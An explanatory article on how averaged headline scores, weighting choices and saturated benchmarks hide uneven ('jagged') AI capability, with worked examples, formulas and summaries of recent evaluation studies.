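# How average scores and saturated benchmarks hide uneven AI capability

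## What a headline score is and what it leaves out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Each question or task in the set is an item. Developers usually announce the result as one figure, the headline score, such as 64% on a test of scientific images or 166 on an index of general capability. Nearly every headline score is an aggregate score, which combines results on many items, most often by averaging them. Two systems with very different strengths can get the same aggregate score, and a reader can't see those differences from the score alone.

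### From items to a number

Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests whether language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can interpret scientific images. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of the firms that build them, runs each of 161 tasks three times and gives the models tools for running code and inspecting the images. A scoring rule then turns every answer into a value, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Accuracy is the sum of these values divided by the number of items. Gemini 4 Carbon, the leader in November 2026, got 103 of the 161 tasks right on all three runs, which gives it a headline score of 64%.

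At that point 483 answers have become one number. Nobody can tell from the 64% which 58 tasks the model missed, or whether it missed each one by a single attempt out of three or failed all three.

A headline score also depends on the scoring rule. If Artificial Analysis had counted a task as solved after one success in three attempts, the models would have scored much closer together, because the top scorers stand apart mainly by succeeding every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 prompts that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly at a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when a model had to get every variant in a family right on every repeated run. The Google DeepMind researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one model in a trial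 group had got wrong, so neither figure estimates how often a model errs on everyday questions. The drop still shows the effect of the scoring rule, because both rules apply to the same prompts.

### Three kinds of headline number

The VIALS-AA score is the simplest kind of headline score, an average over one exam. A composite index combines results from several benchmarks into one number, using a weighting rule or a statistical model. On the index published by the research group Epoch AI, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after its release and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports the opposite order on the company's Intelligence Index, where Astra scores 61, five points below Fable 5.1. The two indexes use different scales, so their scores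 can't be compared directly, but which model ranks higher depends on which tests an index includes and how much each one counts.

The last kind of number comes from people's votes rather than a fixed exam. On the Arena platform, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the one they prefer. A formula like the Elo system in chess then converts wins and losses into ratings. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, lists four companies with ratings between 1,481 (OpenAI) and 1,503 (Anthropic) in March 2026. Under the usual chess formula, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 votes in 100. These ratings measure which answers voters preferred on the prompts they submitted, and voters can prefer an answer that is wrong.

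### Profiles, jaggedness and ceilings

A capability profile lists a system's results by domain, language, difficulty or skill instead of combining them into a single figure. Each line is a disaggregated result, meaning the result for one group of items. Item-level analysis is more detailed and examines which items each system got right. The invented numbers below show why a profile can matter. Each system answered 100 questions in each of four domains.

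| Domain | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 94% | 58% |
| Medicine | 88% | 61% |
| Programming | 66% | 90% |
| Chemistry | 52% | 91% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **75%** |

These systems tie on a leaderboard, so a law firm relying on the leaderboard alone would have to choose between them at random, with an even chance of getting the one that fails 42 questions in 100.

Real systems also differ by subject, though less neatly. Lee shows that Astra's two-point lead on Epoch's index does not hold in every subject. Its mathematics score of 170 is a record, but it trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. On VIALS-AA, the overall leader comes first in only three of the eight domains. But domain scores are noisier than the overall score. If the 161 tasks are spread evenly, each domain has about twenty, so a single task moves a domain score by about five points and a lead may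 depend on one or two answers.

Uneven ability is normal in people too, since few lawyers know much chemistry. Jaggedness is unevenness in which the strong and weak domains do not match what people find easy or hard. *DynaPix* (2026) gives a clear example. It asks models to pick the correct future state of a simulated scene from four candidates, either after a given amount of time or after an event. People found the time items easiest and got 83.3% of them right by majority vote, while the best model scored 27.3%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On the event items, which took people longest, the models did much better, and people did no better than the models. The human scores come from three annotators and 59 items, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the 56-point gap on the time items is large enough to allow for considerable error.

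Averages also lose information at the top of the scale. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so near a test's maximum that differences between systems disappear. A benchmark is saturated when its leading systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them reliably. OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, so a better model could barely raise either score.

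### Where the "jagged frontier" comes from

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) introduced the image of an uneven boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. Co-author Ethan Mollick, a management scholar, did much to spread the shorter phrase "jagged frontier". The study was an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4, then the strongest model available. The rest worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. The researchers randomly assigned the consultants in each half to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing prompts.

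The journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (*Organization Science*, March 2026) reports that, on the suitable tasks, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more work, finished it 25.1% faster and produced better solutions. On the other problem, 84% of consultants without AI reached the correct answer, compared with 71% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the introduction to prompting. Tasks on either side of the line could look equally hard to the consultants.

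The researchers chose the second problem so that the model would fail on it, so the experiment cannot show how common such problems are. It does show that they occur in an ordinary job, and that skilled people do not reliably notice when they have reached one, even in their own field. It also measured the performance of consultants using AI rather than that of the AI alone.

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans credits the phrase "jagged intelligence" to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and describes performance as a terrain where areas of real skill lie next to "holes" full of mistakes. Gans argues that a high average does not make a model easy to work with if users can't tell where the holes are. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) later extended the term to cases where a larger model does worse than a smaller one, or where more steps of reasoning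 lower accuracy.

### Olympiad gold and the time of day

Stanford HAI draws a well-known contrast between competition mathematics and reading a clock. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Yet on ClockBench, which asks 720 questions about 180 analog clocks, the best model in March 2026 read the time correctly 50.6% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. When people misread a clock, their median error was three minutes, while the models' median errors ranged from about one to three hours.

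The comparison is a little loose because the olympiad medal and the clock record belong to different models from different companies. The same data include a tighter comparison within one model. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest Arena rating of any model that month, but it read only 8.9% of the clocks correctly.

Models still read clocks less accurately than people, but the gap has shrunk fast. When Alek Safar launched ClockBench in September 2025, the best model scored 13.3% and people scored 89.1%, as The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported. A year later, according to Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, the leading model scored 66.7% and people 90.7%, so the gap had narrowed from about 76 points to 24. Illingworth attributes the improvement to the benchmark, since clock faces have right answers and anyone can generate labelled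 examples of them. That is plausible, but training on examples does not always generalize. In one study that Stanford HAI describes, models trained on 5,000 synthetic clock images improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and unusual dials. Models' strengths have grown too. Kelly and colleagues contrast today's elementary failures with computer-checked progress, made with AI's help, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion.

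### The case for finer reporting

Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article in *Science*, argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that researchers seldom publish the item-by-item results that would let others check. Their leading example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. The 90% also depended on whose faces were in the test, and the same program would have scored much higher if all of them had been light-skinned.

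In another of their examples, an AI system for breast cancer screening outperformed six radiologists overall, yet missed several cancers that all six had caught. It therefore makes sense to have radiologists and the system check each other's work, but nobody could conclude this from the overall scores.

Burnell and colleagues also object that averaging gives tasks relative weights that nobody defends. For example, the overall score for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, counted understanding sports as much as causal reasoning. They recommend breaking results down by the features that affect performance, designing benchmarks that deliberately vary those features, explaining how any average was calculated, and releasing every system's result on every item along with information about the item. A survey they cite found that only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported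 their evaluation results. They concede that labelling items takes a lot of work and that small slices of data can show patterns that are due to chance. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a later post from Canada's innovation ministry, similarly asks evaluators to publish enough for others to understand and trust a result.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, asks instead why such crude tests worked at all. In a 2026 Quanta Magazine interview, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and the magazine sums up his position as broken but not unfixable. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, recounts how practitioners put test questions on the internet, where model builders competed over them for years, although statistical theory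 called for keeping them hidden. This should have ruined the tests, but the 2012 contest on the image benchmark ImageNet set off the rise of deep learning, the method behind today's systems.

Hardt also describes criticisms of benchmarks, including Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure under competitive pressure stops being a good measure, and the way test scores distort comparisons between machines and humans. None of this contradicts Burnell and colleagues. One number may well be enough to decide which of two methods deserves more work, and benchmarks succeeded at that job. But someone deciding whether to trust a particular system with a particular task needs to know where it fails.

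### Missing a gap, missing a spike

A reader who has only the headline score can miss a gap by taking a high average as assurance that the system is good throughout. In VentureBeat's *Rethinking AI benchmarks*, Burnell says that ChatGPT's 90th-percentile result on the bar exam is not enough to decide on legal use, because the questions it failed may be the ones that matter or come up often. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's own index, on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

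The other error is to take a middling or unchanged average as assurance that nothing stands out, and so miss a spike. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, yet it set a record on Epoch's mathematics index. Spikes matter most in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a system could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds for particular kinds of harm, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. System B in the table above, which averages 75%, could be past such a threshold in chemistry and well short of one everywhere else, and only its chemistry score would show it.

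## How averaging hides strong and weak domains

How far each domain pulls an average depends on its weight. Every average has weights, including the averages whose makers never thought about them.

### Weights are a choice

Suppose a system scores s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₙ in n domains. Its weighted mean is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

where the weights are shares that add up to 1. In a plain average over domains, every weight is 1/n. In an average over items, a domain's weight is its share of the items. The people who collected the questions have then set the weights, perhaps only because some questions were easier to find.

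MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, has 3,153 items in 19 science and mathematics subjects and 10,889 items in the other 38. An average over items therefore gives science and mathematics 22.5% of the weight. An average over subjects, which works out each subject's accuracy first, gives them 19/57, or 33.3%. The choice can decide which of two systems comes out ahead:

| | Science and mathematics | Other subjects | Average over items | Average over subjects |
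|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven system | 60% | 90% | **83.3%** | 80% |
| Even system | 83% | 83% | 83% | **83%** |

The uneven system's average is 90 − 30w, where w is the weight on science and mathematics. This exceeds 83 when w is below 7/30, or about 23.3%, and weighting by item count puts w just under that threshold. Both methods of averaging are valid, though an engineering firm probably wants neither. Averaging over items estimates how often a system correctly answers a question drawn at random from this exam, and averaging over subjects estimates its score in a subject drawn at random.

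Other exams add another layer of averaging. *An Improved Traditional Chinese Evaluation Suite for Foundation Model* (2024) describes a similar exam whose score is averaged by subject, then within four broad categories, then across the categories. Humanities questions make up about 9% of the test (1,763 of 20,118) but a quarter of the final score. On average, a humanities question counts five times as much as one from the category that combines business, health and miscellaneous subjects.

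The evaluation group METR tests AI on long tasks, many of which come in families of close variants. A family of 16 tasks has 16 times the weight of a single-task family if every task counts equally, and the same weight if every family counts equally. METR compromises by weighting each family by the square root of its size, which makes the ratio four to one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) compares all three schemes and treats the weighting as a choice of which problems to average over.

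### When the choice changes the ranking

A system that beats another in every domain ranks ahead under any weighting, but if each system leads in some domain, an evaluator can put either one ahead by giving nearly all the weight to a domain where it leads. *ReLE* (2026), which evaluates Chinese language models on 22 capability dimensions, makes the same point about rankings that reverse between two defensible weightings. In practice, it matters how often the lead changes from one domain to another, and by how much.

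Changing the weights in an average sometimes barely affects how models rank. *FDE-Bench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can set up the environment a piece of software needs to run. Its seven models stayed in the same order when the weights on its four checks changed from 20, 25, 35 and 20% to 25% each. Each check depends on passing the earlier ones, so a model could hardly be strong on the last and weak on the first. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) scores 42 small image-reading models on seven axes, which are less tightly linked, and the same model led under every weighting and averaging method it tried.

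*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) presents BenchHub, a project that labels individual items from 54 existing benchmarks by subject, skill and cultural focus. The labels show that tests people treat as interchangeable cover different mixes of subjects. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the prompts from Arena, the voting platform, but more than half of MMLU. The Korean version of MMLU is 76.1% science and technology, so if a model scores lower on it than on the English version, the difference in subjects may be part of the reason.

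BenchHub then built 1,000-item tests from one pool of questions, 100 for each of four mixtures. In English, a model's average accuracy varied by 3.4 points depending on the mixture, and by 4.95 points for the model that varied most. A difference that large is enough to change several places near the top of many leaderboards.

A scoring rule can also give some tasks more weight than others even when its description lists no weights. The harmonic mean divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so low scores count heavily. The harmonic mean of 90 and 10 is 18, while the ordinary mean is 50. SWE-fficiency, a test of whether coding agents can make software run faster, uses this rule on 498 tasks. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that a single task, on which Claude Opus 4.5 had drastically slowed the program down, carried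 33.6% of the weight in that submission's score. By the formula, dropping that task would raise the score by about half. Penalizing a severe slowdown is reasonable, but a reader who sees only the score can't tell whether the agent was mediocre on hundreds of tasks or terrible on a few.

### Better in every group, worse overall

A system that leads in every domain is guaranteed to lead overall only if both systems' domain scores are weighted the same way. When two systems are tested on different mixes of items, the result can be Simpson's paradox, in which a difference in the combined data reverses or disappears once the data are split into groups. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of statistical reasoning, uses invented medical data in which a drug appears to help patients overall but harms them in every age group.

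The same can happen with AI systems. Suppose two companies each run an assistant for customer requests, and each publishes the share of 1,000 requests its assistant resolved.

| | Easy requests | Hard requests | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant 1 | 190 of 200 (95%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 670 of 1,000 (**67%**) |
| Assistant 2 | 720 of 800 (90%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 820 of 1,000 (**82%**) |

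Assistant 1 does better than its rival on both easy and hard requests, yet it trails by 15 points overall because 80% of its requests were hard, compared with 20% of its rival's. On an even mix, it would lead by 77.5% to 70%.

A fixed benchmark rules this out as long as every system answers every item. The protection weakens if evaluators drop runs that crashed or compare scores from different versions of a test. Success rates from real use have no such protection, and they may well be biased against the better system if people bring it their harder problems.

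*Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) reports a milder case. It tested whether training language models to be less biased about one attribute makes them more biased about others. The pooled results showed no sign of this, but when they were split by context, bias worsened significantly on ambiguous questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, using the term for a pattern that disappears in the pooled results rather than reversing.

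### Loss on the benchmark and loss in use

A company choosing an AI system has a related problem, since its mix of tasks differs from the benchmark's. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), the revised version of economist Joshua Gans's work on "holes" in AI performance discussed earlier, builds a model around this mismatch. In the model, loss in deployment exceeds loss on the benchmark exactly when an organization's most-used tasks are the ones the system handles worst.

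The arithmetic is short. Let eᵢ be the system's error rate on task i, bᵢ the task's weight on the benchmark and uᵢ its share of the organization's work. The average loss is the weighted sum of the error rates, once with each set of weights:

Loss on the benchmark = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

Loss in use = u₁e₁ + u₂e₂ + … + uₙeₙ

Subtracting the first line from the second and collecting the terms for each task gives

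Gap = (u₁ − b₁)e₁ + (u₂ − b₂)e₂ + … + (uₙ − bₙ)eₙ

Here is an invented law office with three tasks:

| Task | Error rate | Benchmark weight | Share of the office's work | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing documents | 5% | 50% | 20% | −1.5 points |
| Drafting letters | 10% | 30% | 20% | −1.0 points |
| Checking citations | 40% | 20% | 60% | +16.0 points |
| **Average loss** | | **13.5%** | **27.0%** | **+13.5 points** |

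The office's error rate is twice the benchmark's, and nearly all of the difference comes from citations. A second office that spends 60% of its time on summaries, 30% on letters and 10% on citations would have an error rate of 10%, which is lower than the benchmark's.

Both sets of weights add up to 1, so the differences between them add up to 0. If the system had the same error rate on every task, the gap would therefore be zero, however badly the benchmark matched the office's work. A gap can arise only when ability is uneven and the weights are mismatched. This is why Gans asks AI providers to report performance by task category, so that each organization can apply its own weights.

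The formula assumes that a system errs on a task as often at work as in the exam, and that all errors are equally serious. The original version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, assumes much more. It places all tasks along a line and lets the correct answer wander randomly from one task to the next. The AI has the correct answers at randomly scattered points and makes the best possible guess everywhere else. Its expected error, measured as squared distance from the truth, is therefore zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. Users bring tasks from anywhere on the line with equal probability and can't see where the known points are.

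Gans illustrates the result with a bridge that has one span of 2 metres and one of 8. The average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the walk on the long span, so the average length of the span they are on is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark that tests each region of knowledge once corresponds to the 5-metre average, while users' experience corresponds to the 6.8-metre one. In general, the error users encounter is 1 + CV² times the error on such a benchmark, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. For randomly scattered points CV is 1, so users encounter twice the error. Training a larger model adds points and shortens every gap, but the ratio stays at two.

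That factor of two holds only if tasks arrive evenly along the line, which puts most of them in the widest gaps. Real users may instead concentrate on popular topics with plentiful training data, and then a benchmark full of rare topics would understate the performance they see. Each organization therefore has to measure whether its benchmark overstates or understates performance for its own users, and the revised version's formula is more useful for that than the factor of two.

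There is some evidence that the weights differ. A newsletter article, *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, reports that Zora Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford matched tests of AI agents to US employment data and found that the tests give software work far more weight than its share of jobs.

The same problem arises with difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a set of weights along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and limits how far a comparison between two models can be distorted when the benchmark's mix of difficulties differs from the target mix. The distortion is at most the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to match the target mix, multiplied by the fastest rate at which the models' performance gap changes with difficulty. If items would have to move 0.2 on average and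 the gap changes by at most 4 points per 0.1 of difficulty, the comparison can be wrong by up to 8 points.

### Measuring the spread that the average drops

The obvious remedy is to publish every domain score, but people also want a single number for how uneven the scores are. The simplest is the range, the best domain score minus the worst. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a domain score from the mean, uses all the domains instead of two. The invented Systems A and B, which both averaged 75%, illustrate the uses and limits of these measures. A scored 94% in law, 88% in medicine, 66% in programming and 52% in chemistry, and B scored 58%, 61%, 90% and 91% in the same domains.

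| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 75 | 75 |
| Range | 42 | 33 |
| Standard deviation | 16.9 | 15.5 |
| HARMONY | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Both systems are about equally uneven, and neither the range nor the standard deviation shows that one is good at law and the other at chemistry.

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) introduces HARMONY, a measure of how fairly a benchmark's average represents a model's performance across its parts. The method sorts the items into clusters, gives each cluster more mass the closer its accuracy is to the model's average, and computes how evenly the mass is spread, from 0 to 1. In the paper's tests of 36 models on 19 benchmarks, thinning out overrepresented items changed scores more on low-HARMONY benchmarks, such as the medical test PubMedQA, than on high-HARMONY ones. But HARMONY measures closeness relative to the typical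 spread of the clusters, so a system whose domains all lie far from its average can still score near 1, as System B does despite a 33-point range. HARMONY is a check on a benchmark's balance and would be a poor way to detect weak domains.

All of these numbers reflect chance as well as ability. If a system had the same 64% chance of solving every task, its scores on domains of 20 tasks each would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points. *GENSTRAT* (2026), which tests models on strategy games, measured how far each model's results depart from what its results on similar games would predict. It ranked nine models by this unevenness in two random halves of the data, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.57. The two most uneven models ranked first and second in both halves, so large differences in unevenness can be detected despite this much noise, but small ones probably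 can't.

BenchHub compares two systems by their profile gap, which is the absolute difference between their accuracies in each category, averaged over categories. For Systems A and B it is (36 + 27 + 24 + 39)/4, or 31.5 points, although their averages are equal. BenchHub tested 15 open-weight models on nearly 33,000 English questions. Among pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points. The median profile gap was 4.70 points across subjects, 5.02 across skills and 4.49 by cultural focus, and the largest subject gap was 8.46.

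If one model in a pair were a little better at everything, its profile gap would be about 1.24 points too. The higher figures mean that which model is better changes from one category to the next. Across all pairs of models, 29.5% reversed their order between science and the category of art and sports. With this many questions, chance can't explain much of the result. An automatic classifier labelled the items by subject with 87% accuracy, and its errors would tend to blur the categories and make the gaps look smaller. However, the models are all well behind today's leaders, and a gap of five points is far smaller than the invented pair's 31.5.

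A five-point difference can still change which model someone buys. The best model on a test built for an English legal chatbot was not the best on a general test balanced by subject. For a guide to traditional Korean art, the top two models stayed the same and only the candidates below them changed.

These measures don't compare a system with people, so they can't distinguish jaggedness from ordinary unevenness. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares a model with people on each task. It subtracts the average human score from the model's score and divides by the human standard deviation to get a z-score. It caps the z-scores, for example at 3 and −3, so that one extreme result can't outweigh the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the capped z-scores, and it is 0 for a model that is better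 or worse than people by the same margin on every task.

The Google DeepMind researchers worked an example with the mathematics contest AIME and the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1:

| | Mathematics (z-score) | Visual puzzles (z-score) | Mean | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

The newer model is stronger and more even, mainly because it caught up on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues offer this only to illustrate the method. With two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, and it depends heavily on whose scores set the baseline. The AIME is an invitation-only contest, so its human average comes from strong mathematics students. Against ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, which would make the indices about 2.0 and 1.3.

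Morris and colleagues concede that the cap's level is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to something meaningful, such as the 99.9th percentile of human performance, a z-score of about 3.1. But any cap excludes gains above it from the index. If a model went from matching the best virologists to far surpassing them, while improving a little at everything else, the index would show it as less jagged than before.

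## How a benchmark stops separating systems

The cap on the jaggedness index is a choice, but any test with a fixed set of items has a maximum score, which a system reaches by answering every item correctly. This limit causes the ceiling effect. In practice, the ceiling is usually below 100% because answer keys contain mistakes.

### From easy items to a ceiling

In a hypothetical exam with 1,000 items, every current system answers 800 correctly. Another 150 are hard enough that only some systems answer them correctly. The answer key is wrong for the last 50, so a system that answers one of them correctly loses the mark.

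| | Accuracy on the 150 contested items | Headline score |
|---|---|---|
| System P | 40% | 86% |
| System Q | 60% | 89% |
| System R | 80% | 92% |
| System T | 100% | 95% |

The 800 easy items add 80 points to every system's score, so they don't help distinguish the systems. Q and R differ by 20 points on the contested items but by only 3 on the overall score. T has mastered the whole exam but gets 95% because the answer key is wrong on the other 5% of items, and any better system will get the same score. A system could score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers, through luck, a shared misconception or having seen the key in training.

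Real benchmarks also contain many items that nearly every model solves and some that none solve. *MMGist* (2026) reports results for 12 models on 23,250 items from 18 benchmarks that combine images and text. On 49.7% of the items, the models' average accuracy was above 90%. No model solved 695 of the items, and a manual check found that 27.8% of those were defective, so some of the apparently hardest questions had no fair answer. The remaining items, which separate the systems, can be few. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top ten entries on SWE-bench Verified, a 500-item test of software repair, all solved the same 285 items and all failed the same 51, so their scores could differ only on the other 164.

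Errors in an answer key can also carry over into later benchmarks that reuse the questions. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found this had happened with errors from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

Wrong answer keys and faulty grading can lower scores so much that a test looks hard when systems can already answer nearly all of it. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review answers that six physics benchmarks had marked wrong. On the three benchmarks drawn from textbooks and exams, the reviewers found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. In one of the other 148, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6) and the key gave √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but an automatic grader marked the model's answer wrong.

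OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, and 78.7% after the review. Its score on CritPt's research-level problems rose from 32.3% to 87.5%.

These gains somewhat overstate the models' performance. The corrected score on Humanity's Last Exam covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, and the reviewers checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so a wrong answer key that matched the model's answer would have stayed in. But dropping bad questions doesn't explain the CritPt result. The model already scored 82.6% on 56 of CritPt's 70 problems before anyone changed a question, when graded against reference answers the physicists had worked out themselves.

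### Why five points near the top are worth more

Going from 90% to 95% halves a system's errors, from 10 in every 100 answers to 5, while going from 50% to 55% cuts them by only a tenth. The gain from 90% to 95% also raises the odds of a right answer from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.1. The same factor would take a system from 50% to 68%.

The comparison that matters depends on how the system is used. If a person checks every answer anyway, five more right answers per hundred are about equally useful whether the system starts at 50% or 90%. But suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, and the steps fail independently. At 90% per step, the job succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. At 50% or 55%, it succeeds less than 1% of the time.

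Errors in the answer key make the difference even larger. On the invented exam, a system that goes from 90% to 95% has eliminated its last 50 real mistakes, and the remaining 50 answers are marked wrong only because of errors in the key.

Once a system's score in a domain reaches the benchmark's ceiling, further gains there no longer show. In an equal average of four domains, a domain at 98% can add at most another half a point, however much the system improves. The profile also misleads, because a system can appear to become more even when the ceiling hides some of its gains. The cap on the jaggedness index can have the same effect.

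*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an attempt to measure some of this hidden growth. Researchers from LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and other institutions took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved. They looked only at newer models' correct solutions to those items, so every model had a perfect score on the material. AI judges compared the solutions in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how well each model would do on harder items.

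Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, this method cut the squared prediction error by a factor of 5.3 compared with a baseline that gives every new model the average ability of the previous generation. The baseline is not very demanding, since it in effect assumes no progress. Still, models with identical scores showed different evidence of their ability in how they worked. The method was less dependable in mathematics and science, where it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten half-years. It also missed an especially large jump when judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025.

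### Saturation and stagnation in 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) made the broadest count of benchmarks that have stopped separating systems in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They collected the top five scores on 60 text benchmarks, mostly ones that major developers use in their reports, and recorded each benchmark's age, size and design.

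Under one definition, a benchmark is saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is stagnated. A stagnated benchmark can start separating systems again after an advance in training methods, but a saturated one leaves little room for scores to rise.

They measure this with a saturation index between 0 and 1. Let s₁ and s₅ be the best and fifth-best scores, as fractions, and m the number of items that count towards the uncertainty. The index takes three steps:

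SE = √(s₁(1 − s₁)/m + s₅(1 − s₅)/m)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, roughly how much the gap would vary by chance. R is the gap divided by SE. When the gap is much smaller than SE, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything below 0.01 very low.

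For m one might expect the number of items, n. By default, however, they use its square root. Their benchmarks run from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they did not want the largest ones to come out as unsaturated merely because of their size. The choice has a big effect. Take a test of 500 items with a best score of 97.0% and a fifth-best of 95.4%:

| | m = √500, or 22.4 | m = 500 |
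|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 5.7 points | 1.2 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.32 |
| Saturation index | 0.92 | 0.17 |
| Label | Very high | Low |

The same leaderboard scores can count as highly saturated or not, depending on whether all 500 items are counted. When the best score is 97%, the top five count as highly saturated by default if they are within a little under 4 points of each other. If all 500 items count, they must be within about 0.7 points.

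The final version keeps the formula and default from the February 2026 preprint but adds a table showing what happens when the settings change. When all the items are counted, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks keep the same label. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changes much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore a reasonable way to compare benchmarks but a weak basis for saying how many are saturated. The main finding, that 29 of the 60 have high or very high saturation, depends heavily on the square root.

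Neither setting is clearly right. Under ordinary sampling theory, every item counts if the items are independent. No plausible overlap between 500 questions would come close to justifying a count of 22, although the formula does ignore the noise that different prompts and test setups add to leaderboards. But a low index does not mean that the test separates its top systems. In the right-hand column the gap is 1.3 standard errors, below the usual requirement of about 2.

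The formula also treats the two scores as if they came from separate exams, but the systems answered the same questions. A score of 97.0% is 485 right answers and 95.4% is 477. If the better system solved everything the other did plus eight more, chance would produce a split that one-sided less than 1% of the time. If it solved 16 questions that the other missed, and missed 8 that the other solved, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. The scores are identical in both cases, so only item-by-item results can distinguish them.

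The index also doesn't check the second condition of the definition. It takes the best score so far as the ceiling, so the leader is always at the ceiling. In one of their worked cases, Akhtar and colleagues give LiveBench, a regularly refreshed test, an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%, which they describe as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks thus include some whose top systems are stuck well below a perfect score, so the share that is saturated in the stricter sense must be smaller.

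### What predicted saturation

When Akhtar and colleagues considered all the properties together, a benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Older benchmarks were more saturated, and larger ones less. The age effect looks modest on its own, since 42.9% of benchmarks released in the past two years were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

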